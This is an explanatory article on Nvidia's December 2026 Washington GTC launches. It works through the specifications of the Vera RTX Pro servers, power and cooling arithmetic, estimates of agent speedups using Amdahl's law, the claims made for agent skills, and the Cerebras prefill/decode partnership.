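# Nvidia's December 2026 launches in Washington: Vera RTX Pro servers, agent software, US factories and research platforms

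## The event and the technology behind the launches

Nvidia designs the chips on which most large AI models run. Since 2009 it has held a conference called GTC, short for GPU Technology Conference, to show new products to developers and customers. About 1,500 people came to the first one, in San Jose, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *11小时国会问询后，黄仁勋突然登台，当众说了声抱歉* (2026). The March 2026 conference in San Jose had more than 30,000 attendees from over 190 countries, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026*. Nvidia also holds smaller editions in other cities, including Berlin from 20 to 22 October 2026 and Washington, D.C., from 30 November to 3 December 2026.

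The Washington programme started with a day of workshops, followed by talks and an exhibition from 1 to 3 December, mostly in the Ronald Reagan Building. On its event page, NVIDIA (2026) invited "public sector professionals" and policymakers as well as the developers, researchers and industry partners it invites everywhere. The sessions reflected this mix, and one panel on the security of AI agents included Emil Michael of the Defense Department and executives from Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In September, Lilly (2026) had warned gamers in *Jensen Huang To Lead NVIDIA GTC Washington Keynote With New AI Reveals* not to expect new graphics cards.

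Nvidia changed its terminology during the autumn. On an earlier version of its event page, the company promised to show how "AI" was speeding up American growth and scientific discovery. By December, it had replaced "AI" with "super intelligence (SI)" in that sentence, although the products are the same.

That earlier page also listed a keynote by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and CEO, for 2 p.m. on Tuesday 1 December, but Huang did not give it. Ian Buck, the vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, opened the talks at that hour instead, and sessions on agent security, open models and robotics followed until shortly after five. The other Nvidia speakers were Justin Boitano, Kari Briski and Rev Lebaredian. The company had published 15 announcements before the talks began. Nvidia's shares were up more than 5% at one point in premarket trading that morning, the financial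 news agency Cailian Press reported in 中金在线's *英伟达链欢腾大涨！算力巨头GTC大会前连发15条公告* (2026).

Nvidia was making its case as a builder of American industry in the same week that Congress was asking whether its chips had helped China. Huang spent that Tuesday answering House members' questions behind closed doors, for more than 11 hours (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had resigned on 12 November after reports of alleged extramarital affairs, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump had supported him (Takahashi, 2026, *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy*). One of the women, Alice Huang, is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told the House members that Nvidia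 had "not sold restricted chips" to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*). On 3 December he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, where he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted its technology or violated export controls, and denied giving Alice Huang sensitive company information (Associated Press, in The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips; Nvidia and the Justice Department are both still investigating.

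Huang did reach the conference in the end, walking on stage unannounced on Wednesday 2 December. He spoke to about 600 people, according to an analyst's estimate reported by CBS News in *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia event*.

### Inside an AI server

Most of the hardware news concerned servers, and a server for AI work contains several kinds of processor. If an engineer asks an AI model to find the weakest point in the design of a metal bracket, the request arrives through the network card, which connects the server to other machines. On many servers, a data processing unit (DPU) handles that traffic. The DPU is a small computer that takes over encryption, storage traffic and firewall rules, freeing the main processor for other work.

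The main processor is the CPU, which runs the operating system and ordinary programs. In the example, it opens the design file, keeps track of the job and starts each next step. The AI model runs on the GPU because a language model spends most of its computing time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products, and no result depends on any other. A server CPU can divide this work among perhaps one or two hundred fast cores, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that all work at once.

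Much work cannot be divided this way. A program has to open a file before it can search it, and search it before it can decide what to do with the results. Fast CPU cores help with such sequences and a GPU mostly does not, which is Nvidia's argument for also selling its own CPU.

That CPU is Vera, which Nvidia launched earlier in 2026. In November, Nvidia described it as its first fully custom CPU for data centers. Its predecessor, Grace, used an off-the-shelf design from the British company Arm. Until December, Martin notes, customers could get Vera only as part of a complete rack.

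Vera uses Arm's instruction set, while Intel's and AMD's server CPUs use x86. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, each with its own numerical code. A compiler turns readable source code into a sequence of these codes, so an Arm processor can't directly run a program compiled for x86. Anyone with the source code can usually recompile it for Arm. A company that bought its software ready-made has to wait for the supplier to offer an Arm version or run the old one through a translator, which makes it slower.

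Servers also come in two formats, and for many buyers the format matters more than the chip. A standard server is a flat metal box that slides into a rack, which is a tall steel frame. Its height is measured in units of 1.75 inches, so a "2U" server is 3.5 inches tall. Fans cool it, and a company can install one beside its existing machines. A rack-scale system is a whole rack built as one product. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, so that software can treat the GPUs almost as a single large one. Such a rack needs liquid cooling and far more electricity than many company server rooms can supply. The new Vera RTX Pro servers put Vera CPUs and RTX Pro Blackwell GPUs into the standard, air-cooled format.

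None of this speeds up a program that was never adapted to GPUs. CUDA-X, Nvidia's collection of software libraries, helps with that adaptation by providing ready-made routines for simulation, data analysis, engineering and similar work that run on Nvidia's GPUs. If the program that tests the bracket calls these routines, the GPU does the heavy calculation; otherwise the CPU does it. Nvidia's speed figures for the Vera RTX Pro servers apply to programs that call these routines.

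### Agents, tokens and open models

Nvidia marketed nearly all of this for running agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by using tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or start a simulation. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent therefore uses the CPU and the GPU in turn, and a slow tool delays every later step.

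An agent can also do damage, because it works with real files and programs. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the software inside can access. Nvidia's OpenShell is an open-source sandbox for agents. The December announcements also included "agent skills", which teach an agent to operate a particular tool.

A model processes and generates text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It runs in two stages that strain the hardware differently. During prefill, the model takes in the whole prompt, and because all the tokens are already available, the GPU can process them together, limited by how much arithmetic it can do. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. For every token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training,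 from memory again.

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 16 gigabytes. If it serves a single user, a 500-token answer means moving about 8 terabytes from memory to the processor, because the weights are read again for each token. Faster memory therefore often helps more than faster arithmetic during decode. Serving many users at once reduces the traffic per user, since they can all share each read.

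This is why Nvidia spent part of its event on chips that are not GPUs. Groq and Cerebras both built processors that keep weights in very fast memory on the chip. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system uses Groq's design. In the partnership with Cerebras, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks handle prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines handle decode. Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two and moves the intermediate data between them.

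An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, users send their text to the provider's computers and pay for the answer. Nvidia gives away open models under several names, including Nemotron for language and Alpamayo for vehicles and other machines that move. It has a commercial interest in doing so because people who run models themselves need hardware, which Nvidia sells.

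### What was ready on 1 December

Several of the products in the Washington coverage had appeared earlier in the year. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) had described two of them in October: DSX POD, a data center module built and tested in a factory before delivery, and the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a blueprint that combines OpenShell with Nvidia's processors and security software. In Washington, Nvidia named Foxconn in Houston as a manufacturer of DSX POD and announced more users of OpenShell, listing ten American companies that had adopted it, including IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow. The Vera Rubin and Groq 3 hardware dated from the San Jose conference in March.

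The table sorts the main items by how far along they were. Most of the dates come from the Cailian Press report and a second Chinese summary of Nvidia's announcements, *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026). The two sources are consistent wherever they overlap.

| Item | What it is | Status on 1 December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodonFM 5B | Open model for RNA research | Available | 杨 |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Open model for robots and industrial vehicles | Available | 杨 |
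| Groq 3 LPX | System for running models with very little delay | In full production; first shown in March | 中金在线, StorageReview |
| OpenShell | Sandbox software for agents | In use at named companies; reference architecture announced in Berlin in October | NVIDIA, Patrizio |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | Small open model for quick choices, such as which tool to use | Due mid-December 2026 | 杨 |
| Nvidia and Cerebras system | Prefill on Nvidia GPUs, decode on Cerebras chips | Due on Cerebras's cloud service in 2026; installation at customers' sites begun | 中金在线, 杨 |
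| Nemotron 4 Super | Open model for long agent tasks | Due early 2027 | 中金在线, 杨 |
| DSX POD containers from Foxconn | Factory-built data center modules | Due early 2027; design announced in Berlin in October | 中金在线, Patrizio |
| Vera RTX Pro servers | Standard servers with Vera CPUs | Due first half of 2027 | Martin |
| Kyber Galaxy | Vera Rubin system for SpaceX satellites | Plan; launch intended for 2027 | 凤凰网 |
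| Colosseum 2.0 | Test facility for 6G wireless at Northeastern University | Plan | 中金在线, 杨 |
| US production worth up to $500 billion | Computing equipment made by Nvidia and its suppliers | Plan, restated from earlier | 中金在线 |

News reports did not always distinguish between these stages. 凤凰网 described Nemotron 4 as a family of models that Nvidia had launched and companies could download and modify, although the first model was still weeks or months away. The Vera RTX Pro servers are even further off. In December, a company could read the specification and discuss an order with Cisco, Dell, HPE or Lenovo, but it could not yet test its own software on a finished machine from any of them.

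## Reading the specification of a Vera RTX Pro server

Until the first Vera RTX Pro servers go on sale in 2027, buyers have to rely on published specifications. Martin reported that Nvidia plans machines in two standard heights, 2U and 4U, with two or eight GPUs each. HPE has already named its own Vera server, the ProLiant Compute DL394 Gen12, which Nvidia also lists for 2027.

Giga Computing, the server subsidiary of the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, gave more detail about the server it showed in Washington, the XV45-VC0-AS1. This 4U server has two Vera CPUs, eight RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPUs and up to 3 TB of main memory. The company's press release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Giga Computing Unveils New NVIDIA Vera RTX PRO Server at NVIDIA GTC*, also lists the network ports, drives, fans and power supplies. The specification of a similar Supermicro server, the 2U ARS-222GL-NR,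 provides some of the missing details. That server has two Vera CPUs and takes up to four of the same GPUs. Supermicro is aiming it at telecom operators, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro представила сервер ARC MGX 2U с двумя чипами NVIDIA Vera* (2026).

Both companies followed MGX, Nvidia's modular design for servers. In an MGX server the board with the main processors is a module, and Nvidia says manufacturers can fit either x86 or Vera modules into the same basic machine. Since November 2025, Giga Computing has sold an Intel-based server, the XL44-SX2-AAS1, with up to eight of the same GPUs. Giga Computing (2025) announced it with the previous generation of network cards. Like the Vera model, it has four 3,200-watt power supplies and ten 80-millimetre fans, so it is a fair guide to details missing from the Vera model's specification.

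### What each part does during a task

If an engineer asks an agent whether a lighter version of a bracket will hold, the agent has to find old test reports, run a simulation and write an answer.

The request comes in through the BlueField, Nvidia's DPU. The CPU then starts a sandbox for the agent and passes the prompt to a language model on the GPUs. The model writes a search request, and the CPU runs it on an index of the company's documents. If the reports are on another machine, they also arrive through the BlueField.

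The CPU adds the text it found to the prompt, and the GPUs process it. The model then requests the simulation. The CPU prepares the input, a mesh of small elements in the shape of the bracket, and copies it to a GPU, which calculates the stress in each element and returns the results. The model uses these results to write an answer, which the BlueField encrypts before it leaves the server.

The ConnectX-9 network cards may be little used here. They mainly carry data between GPUs in different servers when a model or simulation is too large for one machine. Giga Computing's server has eight ConnectX-9 ports, or one per GPU, each running at up to 400 gigabits a second. The cards also contain a switch that connects components inside the server.

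Nvidia specifies BlueField-4 for the Vera RTX Pro line in its announcement, but Giga Computing lists the older BlueField-3. A buyer whose security plans depend on BlueField-4 should ask which one the server will ship with.

The RTX Pro 6000 is a graphics card as well as an AI processor, with 188 units for tracing light rays and 24,064 general-purpose cores. It has 96 GB of memory, which it can read at 1,597 GB a second. Lenovo Press lists the card's speed for numbers of up to 32 bits, but not for 64-bit numbers. Language models don't need 64-bit numbers, but many engineering and scientific simulations do, so the card's 64-bit speed is worth testing before buying the server mainly for simulation.

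### What is new in Vera

Nvidia published a white paper on the Vera chip in July 2026 and presented the chip's design in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers the talk, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* reproduces much of the white paper.

Each Vera has 88 cores and can run 176 threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. The cores are the main new part, since Grace already used Nvidia's own internal network to connect its Arm-designed cores with the memory. Nvidia calls the new core design Olympus and says it completes 1.5 times as many instructions per clock cycle as the previous generation.

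Nvidia put much of its effort into running programs that jump around unpredictably, as agents' tools tend to. Programs often reach points where they can continue in one of two ways. A modern core predicts which and starts work early, but a wrong prediction wastes that work. Olympus adds a small neural network to improve the predictions. It also has what Nvidia calls a graph prefetcher, which helps when one memory lookup supplies the address of the next. An ordinary core must finish the first lookup before starting the second, but Olympus learns the pattern and fetches the second item in advance. Searching a document index involves many such chains, so the feature should help with the retrieval step in the bracket example, although Nvidia's description doesn't show by how much.

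Most server CPUs that run two threads on one core let them compete for its resources, so a busy thread can slow the other. Vera also differs here, because it divides the core's resources between the two threads, a method Nvidia calls spatial multithreading. The company says total performance is the same as with the conventional method and each thread's speed varies less. That is useful on a server with hundreds of sandboxes, where one agent's heavy job would otherwise delay another agent's short one.

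Vera uses LPDDR5X memory, a low-power type common in phones and thin laptops. Manufacturers normally solder it in place, but Vera's comes in removable modules called SOCAMM2, so a technician can replace a faulty one. Each CPU supports up to 1.5 TB, which NVIDIA says is three times as much as the previous generation supported.

Nvidia gives the memory bandwidth as up to 1.2 TB a second, which matches a calculation from the design. Eight 128-bit memory controllers move 1,024 bits (128 bytes) at a time. At 9.6 billion transfers a second, that makes 1,229 GB a second, or about 14 GB a second for each of the 88 cores. In Nvidia's own test, each core received 12.7 GB a second, about 91% of the theoretical maximum.

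The memory needs only 30 to 40 watts per CPU, compared with Nvidia's figure of well over 100 watts for conventional memory in large servers. The saving is substantial in a rack full of CPUs, but in Giga Computing's server it is perhaps 130 watts for the two CPUs, less than 3% of what eight GPUs can draw.

Manufacturers can set the Vera CPU's power limit anywhere from 250 to 450 watts. A lower limit generally makes the processor run more slowly under full load. Supermicro allows no more than 350 watts per CPU in its air-cooled 2U machine, and Giga Computing has not stated a limit for its 4U machine. A benchmark of Vera at 450 watts may therefore overstate the performance of the server a customer receives.

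### The link between CPU and GPU

The Vera RTX Pro server connects its CPUs to its RTX Pro 6000 GPUs through PCIe 5.0, the ordinary standard for expansion cards. Supermicro lists a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection between CPU and GPU in its Vera machine, and Lenovo Press lists the RTX Pro 6000 as having no NVLink support. The server therefore lacks the NVLink-C2C connection that lets Vera and the Rubin GPUs share memory in the rack systems, which carries 900 GB a second in each direction.

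Giga Computing's press release advertises NVLink-C2C at up to 900 GB a second, but that link connects the two Vera CPUs to each other, not to the GPUs. The release also mentions PCIe Gen 6, which is twice as fast as Gen 5, but the GPU card supports only Gen 5, so the final link to the card runs at Gen 5 speed.

A PCIe 5.0 lane carries 32 gigabits a second in each direction, so 16 lanes carry 512 gigabits, or 64 GB, a second before overheads. NVLink-C2C is 14 times as fast. Filling a card's 96 GB of memory from CPU memory takes at least 1.5 seconds over PCIe and would take about a tenth of a second over NVLink-C2C.

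The slower link hardly matters for the bracket, because a 2 GB simulation input crosses in about 30 milliseconds and the simulation may run for minutes. It does matter when the data are too large for the GPU's memory and the GPU has to keep fetching more from the CPU's memory. It also matters when several GPUs share one language model, because they have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Supermicro's page lists an optional NVLink bridge between GPUs, but according to Lenovo's figures, this card can't use one.

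### What size of model fits

Two cards have 192 GB of memory in total, and eight have 768 GB. The model's weights can't fill all of it, since the GPUs also store intermediate data for every conversation in progress. The table sets aside a quarter for this as a rough allowance, but long documents or many simultaneous users would need more.

The number of weights that fit in the remaining memory depends on how precisely the server stores them. Two bytes per weight is common, but operators often compress models to one byte or half a byte per weight, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The power figures use NVIDIA's stated adjustable range of 400 to 600 watts for the card.

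| | Two cards | Eight cards |
|---|---|---|
| Total GPU memory | 192 GB | 768 GB |
| Memory available for weights | 144 GB | 576 GB |
| Largest model at two bytes per weight | 72 billion weights | 288 billion weights |
| Largest model at one byte per weight | 144 billion weights | 576 billion weights |
| Largest model at half a byte per weight | 288 billion weights | About 1.15 trillion weights |
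| GPU power | 0.8–1.2 kW | 3.2–4.8 kW |

These figures apply when the language model uses every card, but the bracket agent also needs a GPU for its simulation. On a two-card server, that leaves one card for the model, enough for only 36 billion weights at two bytes each. An eight-card server could reserve two cards for simulations and still hold a model of 216 billion weights.

A model that fits may still be slow. If a model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the two cards have to read 140 GB for every token they generate. Together they can read about 3,200 GB a second, so a single user would get at most 23 tokens a second, and in practice fewer. Models that use only some of their weights for each token run faster.

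### Power and cooling

The GPUs use most of the electricity. In Giga Computing's server, two Veras at their maximum setting add 0.9 kW and their memory adds up to 0.08 kW, bringing the total to about 5.8 kW. That excludes the network cards, drives and fans, for which the company hasn't published figures.

The power supplies set an upper limit on the server's power draw. It has four 3.2 kW supplies, which Giga Computing describes as redundant. If one is a spare, as it is on the related Intel-based server in Source Code's *Gigabyte Server XL44-SX2-AAS1*, the other three can deliver 9.6 kW. The server probably draws around 7 kW under full load. The same sum for a server with two cards and two Veras comes to 2.2 kW, not counting the smaller parts.

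Power and cooling, rather than space, limit how many of these servers an ordinary air-cooled rack can take. A rack with 10 kW of power and cooling, a plausible figure for a company server room, can take one eight-card server, or three or four two-card servers. Ten of the 4U machines would fit in a standard 42-unit rack, but they would need about 70 kW. A company that wants several eight-card servers will have to spread them over several racks or upgrade the room.

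The room also has to stay cool. Supermicro specifies 10 to 35 °C for its Vera server, and Giga Computing (2026) allows no more than 30 °C for the Intel-based counterpart. The Vera announcement covered only air-cooled models, although NVIDIA (2026) listed a liquid-cooled 6U version of the earlier RTX Pro server in January.

A Vera Rubin NVL72 needs as much power as about 20 of the 10 kW racks above, though estimates of its consumption vary. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, a post on the Korean blog valley.town, puts such racks at 180 to 220 kW, while 电子产品世界's *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026) described the design that Nvidia published in October as a 250 kW rack. The higher number may be the capacity of the power system, with normal consumption below it.

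It also needs pipes for cooling liquid, because the trays that hold the processors have no fans. According to NVIDIA, the liquid can enter at 45 °C, warm enough for outside air to cool it again without refrigeration. An air-cooled server needs much cooler air, which in a hot climate usually means running air conditioning.

2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* lists 20.7 TB of total memory for the NVL72's 72 GPUs. That is about 80 to 115 GB per kilowatt, almost the same range as the eight-card Vera RTX Pro server. The rack's advantage is therefore speed, because its memory is faster and NVLink lets a very large model run across all 72 GPUs. A company that can accept slower answers, and whose model fits on eight cards, doesn't need to rebuild its server room to run it.

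### Prices and missing figures

Neither Nvidia nor Giga Computing announced a price. Giga Computing also left out the server's total power draw, the power limit of its CPUs and the room temperatures it can tolerate, and a buyer needs all three to plan an installation.

Rackables lists a 4U Intel server, the *Supermicro SYS-422GA-NRT-01-G2*, with four of the same GPUs and 1 TB of memory for $109,179. A Vera server with eight cards would presumably cost much more, since it has twice as many GPUs.

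Giga Computing's one claim about cost is that an eight-GPU server gives twice the "CapEx efficiency per GPU" of a two-GPU one, because the GPUs share the cost of the other components. If this means half the purchase cost per GPU, the processors, memory, network cards and chassis would together have to cost as much as four GPUs. If a GPU costs G and everything else costs S, each GPU costs G + S/2 in the small server and G + S/8 in the large one, and the first is twice the second only if S equals 4G. If the other components cost as much as two GPUs, the large server would save 37.5% per GPU. The saving shrinks further if the two-GPU server uses a cheaper chassis and fewer network cards, as a 2U machine probably would.

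## Working out how much faster an agent would run

An agent's running time is the time its language model takes to read and write text plus the time its tools take to run. Nvidia's December announcements included a speedup for each, but a buyer will rarely see the advertised multiple on a whole task because each speedup applies to only part of the work.

Suppose the agent that checks the bracket takes ten minutes, six running the model and four running tools. These numbers are made up, and real splits vary a lot. An agent that writes long programs may spend nearly all its time generating text, while one that runs large simulations mostly waits for them to finish. Agent software can usually log when each tool call starts and ends, so a company can work out its own split from a few days of ordinary use.

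### The 200-fold claim for tools

NVIDIA says a Vera RTX Pro server runs agents' tools up to 200 times as fast as "x86 CPU-only servers" if the tools use NVIDIA's CUDA-X libraries. This compares a server with GPUs to one without. Work that suits a GPU can easily run tens of times faster on one, whichever CPU the server has.

Martin reported that the applications Nvidia had in mind include simulation, design, analytics, engineering and scientific computing. 中金在线 described the 200-fold speedup as the maximum for some of these applications, and 杨 warned that not every agent task would speed up that much. In its summary of the announcement, Nvidia didn't specify which application reached 200, which x86 processor it used for comparison or how many GPUs the new server had. The number of GPUs could change the result fourfold, since the line runs from two GPUs to eight.

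In 2025, Nvidia claimed that the earlier RTX Pro servers ran up to 45 times as fast as machines with no GPU. Both generations use the same RTX Pro 6000 card, so a better GPU can't explain the jump from 45 to 200, but more cards could. If the old figure came from a server with two cards and the new one from a server with eight, the extra cards alone would raise 45 to about 180. Nvidia may also have chosen a different application or improved its software. It said the earlier servers were 18 times as energy efficient, which implies that they drew about 2.5 times as much power as the machines without GPUs while working.

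None of this shows how much Vera contributes. Martin found no comparison in Nvidia's public materials between the new servers and RTX Pro servers with Intel or AMD processors. Nvidia claims a much smaller gain for the CPU alone, up to twice the speed on important agent workloads. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, collects results from the company's partners, most of which fall between 1.5 and 2.2 times.

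Slow storage can also limit a GPU tool's speed. Two of the CUDA-X libraries, cuDF for tables and cuVS for searching document indexes, plug into programs that many companies already use, such as DuckDB, pandas and Elasticsearch. A GPU scanning compressed files in a format like Parquet needs at least 35 GB a second from storage, according to NVIDIA (2026). In the usual arrangement, where storage traffic passes through the BlueField-4, each GPU gets only 12.5 GB a second. At that rate, eight GPUs would take ten seconds to read 1 TB, compared with less than four seconds at 35 GB a second each.

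Nvidia's remedy is to send storage traffic through the ConnectX cards, which can deliver up to 50 GB a second per GPU, but the buyer's storage has to be equally fast. With an old storage system, the GPUs in a Vera RTX Pro server may spend most of a data query waiting.

### What a faster tool does for the whole task

The computer designer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

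speed-up of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of the original running time that stays the same. NVIDIA also cites Amdahl's law when it presents Vera as a CPU for agents' tools.

In the bracket example, p is 0.4. With s at 200, the formula gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.6 + 0.002), or 1.66. The four minutes of tool time shrink to about a second, but the agent still needs six minutes for the model. For this agent, it hardly matters whether Nvidia's figure of 200 is right, because tools 20 times as fast would already give a speed-up of 1.61, and infinitely fast tools would give only 1.67.

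The size of the speedup matters more when tools take up most of the time. If they took 95% of it, running them 200 times as fast would make the whole task 18 times as fast, while running them 20 times as fast would make it about 10 times as fast.

To make the bracket agent any faster, the company has to speed up the model. If the model also ran five times as fast, its six minutes would shrink to 72 seconds and the whole task would finish in 73 seconds, about 8.2 times as fast as before.

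Even that overstates the speedup, because it treats all the tool time as CUDA-X work and all the model time as decode, the generation of new tokens. Some tool time goes to opening files, starting sandboxes and running ordinary scripts, which stay on the CPU, and some model time goes to prefill, or reading the prompt. The table splits the same ten minutes into smaller parts, again with assumed numbers, and adds one improvement at a time.

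| Seconds spent on | Decode | Prefill | Simulation | Other tools | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 300 | 60 | 150 | 90 | 600 | 1 |
| Simulation 200 times as fast | 300 | 60 | 0.75 | 90 | 451 | 1.33 |
| Other tools also twice as fast | 300 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 406 | 1.48 |
| Decode also five times as fast | 60 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 166 | 3.6 |

The 8.2 falls to 3.6 when the improvements don't cover all of the work. By the last row, prefill takes as long as decode, and a company that wants to go even faster would do best to shorten its prompts. These calculations assume that the steps happen one after another. An agent that can keep working while a simulation runs has less waiting time to save.

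### Agent skills and the 60% figure

An agent gets the 200-fold speedup in the stress calculation only if it can call the fast library. If it writes an ordinary Python script instead, the calculation runs on the CPU. NVIDIA (2026) explained on its technical blog in August that even capable models with good documentation can waste steps looking for the right tool and tokens on failed attempts.

Agent skills are meant to prevent this. A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of job, often with example code. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task needs them. A skill for a simulation library might explain which solver suits which problem and what to do when the calculation doesn't converge. A company can add or correct a skill without retraining the model.

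The skills Nvidia vouches for, which it calls "NVIDIA-verified", cover tools such as the CUDA-X libraries. In July, it began offering engineering agents two libraries, cuISS and cuDSS, that solve the large systems of equations found in simulations, according to CBINEWS's *NVIDIA 扩展 Agent Toolkit，重塑全球工程、设计与制造方式* (2026). The bracket's stress calculation produces such a system. Many of these solvers depend on the card's unlisted 64-bit speed, so even a correctly written call could fall far short of a 200-fold speedup.

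Nvidia says its verified skills help agents perform tasks "with 60% more accuracy". 杨 reported this as "up to" 60%, which would make it the best result rather than the average. In its summary, Nvidia didn't list the tasks, define accuracy or say what it compared the skills with. The natural comparison is with the same agent without the skill, but a comparison with an agent that has the ordinary documentation would be tougher and more useful.

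Nvidia also didn't say whether the 60% is relative or in percentage points. The wording suggests a relative gain, such as from 50% of tasks done correctly to 80%. A 60-point gain would be much bigger, for example from 30% to 90%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the agents must have started at 62.5% or lower if the gain was relative, or at 40% or lower if it was in points. Either way, they got more than a third of the tasks wrong without the skills. Companies whose agents already handle their tools well can expect a smaller gain.

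The effect also seems to depend heavily on the tool. *NVIDIA measures agents at 19 percent on DOCA without skills* (2026), an article on APIs.io, reports an October result for DOCA, Nvidia's software kit for programming its DPUs. Agents scored 19% without skills and 100% with them. DOCA is specialised and has far fewer public code examples than a library like pandas, so a model probably learns little about it in training, which would leave more for a skill to add.

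Better accuracy also saves time. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts and starts again after each failure needs two on average. At an 80% success rate it needs 1.25, so the average task finishes 1.6 times as fast. That is almost the same gain as the bracket agent got from tools running 200 times as fast, and it doesn't require a new server. This calculation assumes that someone or something notices each failure, and that the attempts are independent. An agent that misunderstands a library may repeat its mistake, in which case a skill helps more than the calculation suggests.

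A company can measure this with SkillEvaluator, an experimental Nvidia program. It tests a skill's security, its overlap with other skills and its effect on the agent's performance in three stages, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator Tests AI-Agent Skills Across Three Review Stages* (2026). The test tasks should come from the company's own work, because a skill's author will naturally test it on the cases they had in mind.

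### Splitting the model's work with Cerebras

In the bracket example, the model takes most of the time, and Nvidia's partnership with Cerebras is aimed at that part. Each Cerebras CS-3 system contains one processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. In the joint design, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, do the prefill and CS-3 systems do the decode.

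When the agent sends a prompt, Nvidia's Dynamo software chooses which machines will handle it. The GPUs process the prompt and produce a key-value cache, or KV cache, which holds two lists of numbers for every token in every layer of the model. The model uses these numbers each time it generates a new token, so it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again.

The cache then has to reach the CS-3. 中金在线 credited Dynamo with the transfer, but Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, attributes it to a Cerebras program called KVPortal and says Dynamo does the scheduling. KVPortal runs on the Nvidia GPUs and uses remote direct memory access, which copies data between machines' memories with little work for either CPU. The CS-3 then generates the answer. If the answer is a tool request, the tool's result goes back to the GPUs as new text to process, and the cycle repeats.

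The split is due to memory. A CS-3 has 44 GB of memory on its wafer and can read it at 21,000 TB a second, while a GB300 NVL72 rack has 20 TB of GPU memory and reads it at up to 576 TB a second, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). One CS-3 therefore reads its memory about 36 times as fast as the whole rack but holds less than 1/400 as much. That speed suits decode, while the GPUs supply the arithmetic that prefill needs.

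Talpade (2026) writes in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that the wafer has 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a typical GB300 GPU. The figures for the CS-3 give a ratio of about 2,600, so the larger number may describe one of Cerebras's newer systems.

Because each CS-3 system has a small memory, the model with 70 billion weights from the previous section, which takes up 140 GB at two bytes a weight, needs at least four of them. Cerebras puts two systems in a rack rated at 55 kW, and Voltgrid News gives 135 kW for a GB300 rack built by Lenovo. One Nvidia rack and two Cerebras racks would need up to 245 kW, compared with around 7 kW for an eight-card Vera RTX Pro server. Few companies will install that in their own building. They are more likely to rent it and send their prompts to someone else's data center.

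### The cost of moving the cache

The transfer adds a delay before the first token of every answer. For a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes each, the cache grows by about 0.33 MB per token. A 10,000-token prompt therefore produces 3.3 GB, and a 100,000-token prompt produces 33 GB. A network link of 400 gigabits a second carries 50 GB a second, so the transfer takes 0.07 seconds for the shorter prompt and 0.66 seconds for the longer one. Using several links together would shorten the delay, and network congestion would lengthen it.

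Splitting the work saves time only if the model generates enough tokens to make up for the transfer delay. Cerebras says its systems generate up to 3,000 tokens a second. If a GPU system generates 100 a second with the same model, it takes 5 seconds to produce a 500-token answer. With the long prompt, the split system takes about 0.8 seconds, including the transfer. But an agent often generates only a short tool request. For a 50-token request, the split system is slower, taking nearly 0.7 seconds compared with 0.5 for the GPU system.

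An agent that makes 30 tool calls with such a long prompt would spend 20 seconds on transfers if the whole cache crossed the network each time. The system could avoid most of this delay by keeping the older part of the cache on the Cerebras side and sending only the new part. A buyer should time a complete task with many tool calls, because a test with a single long answer would overstate the split system's speed for most agents.

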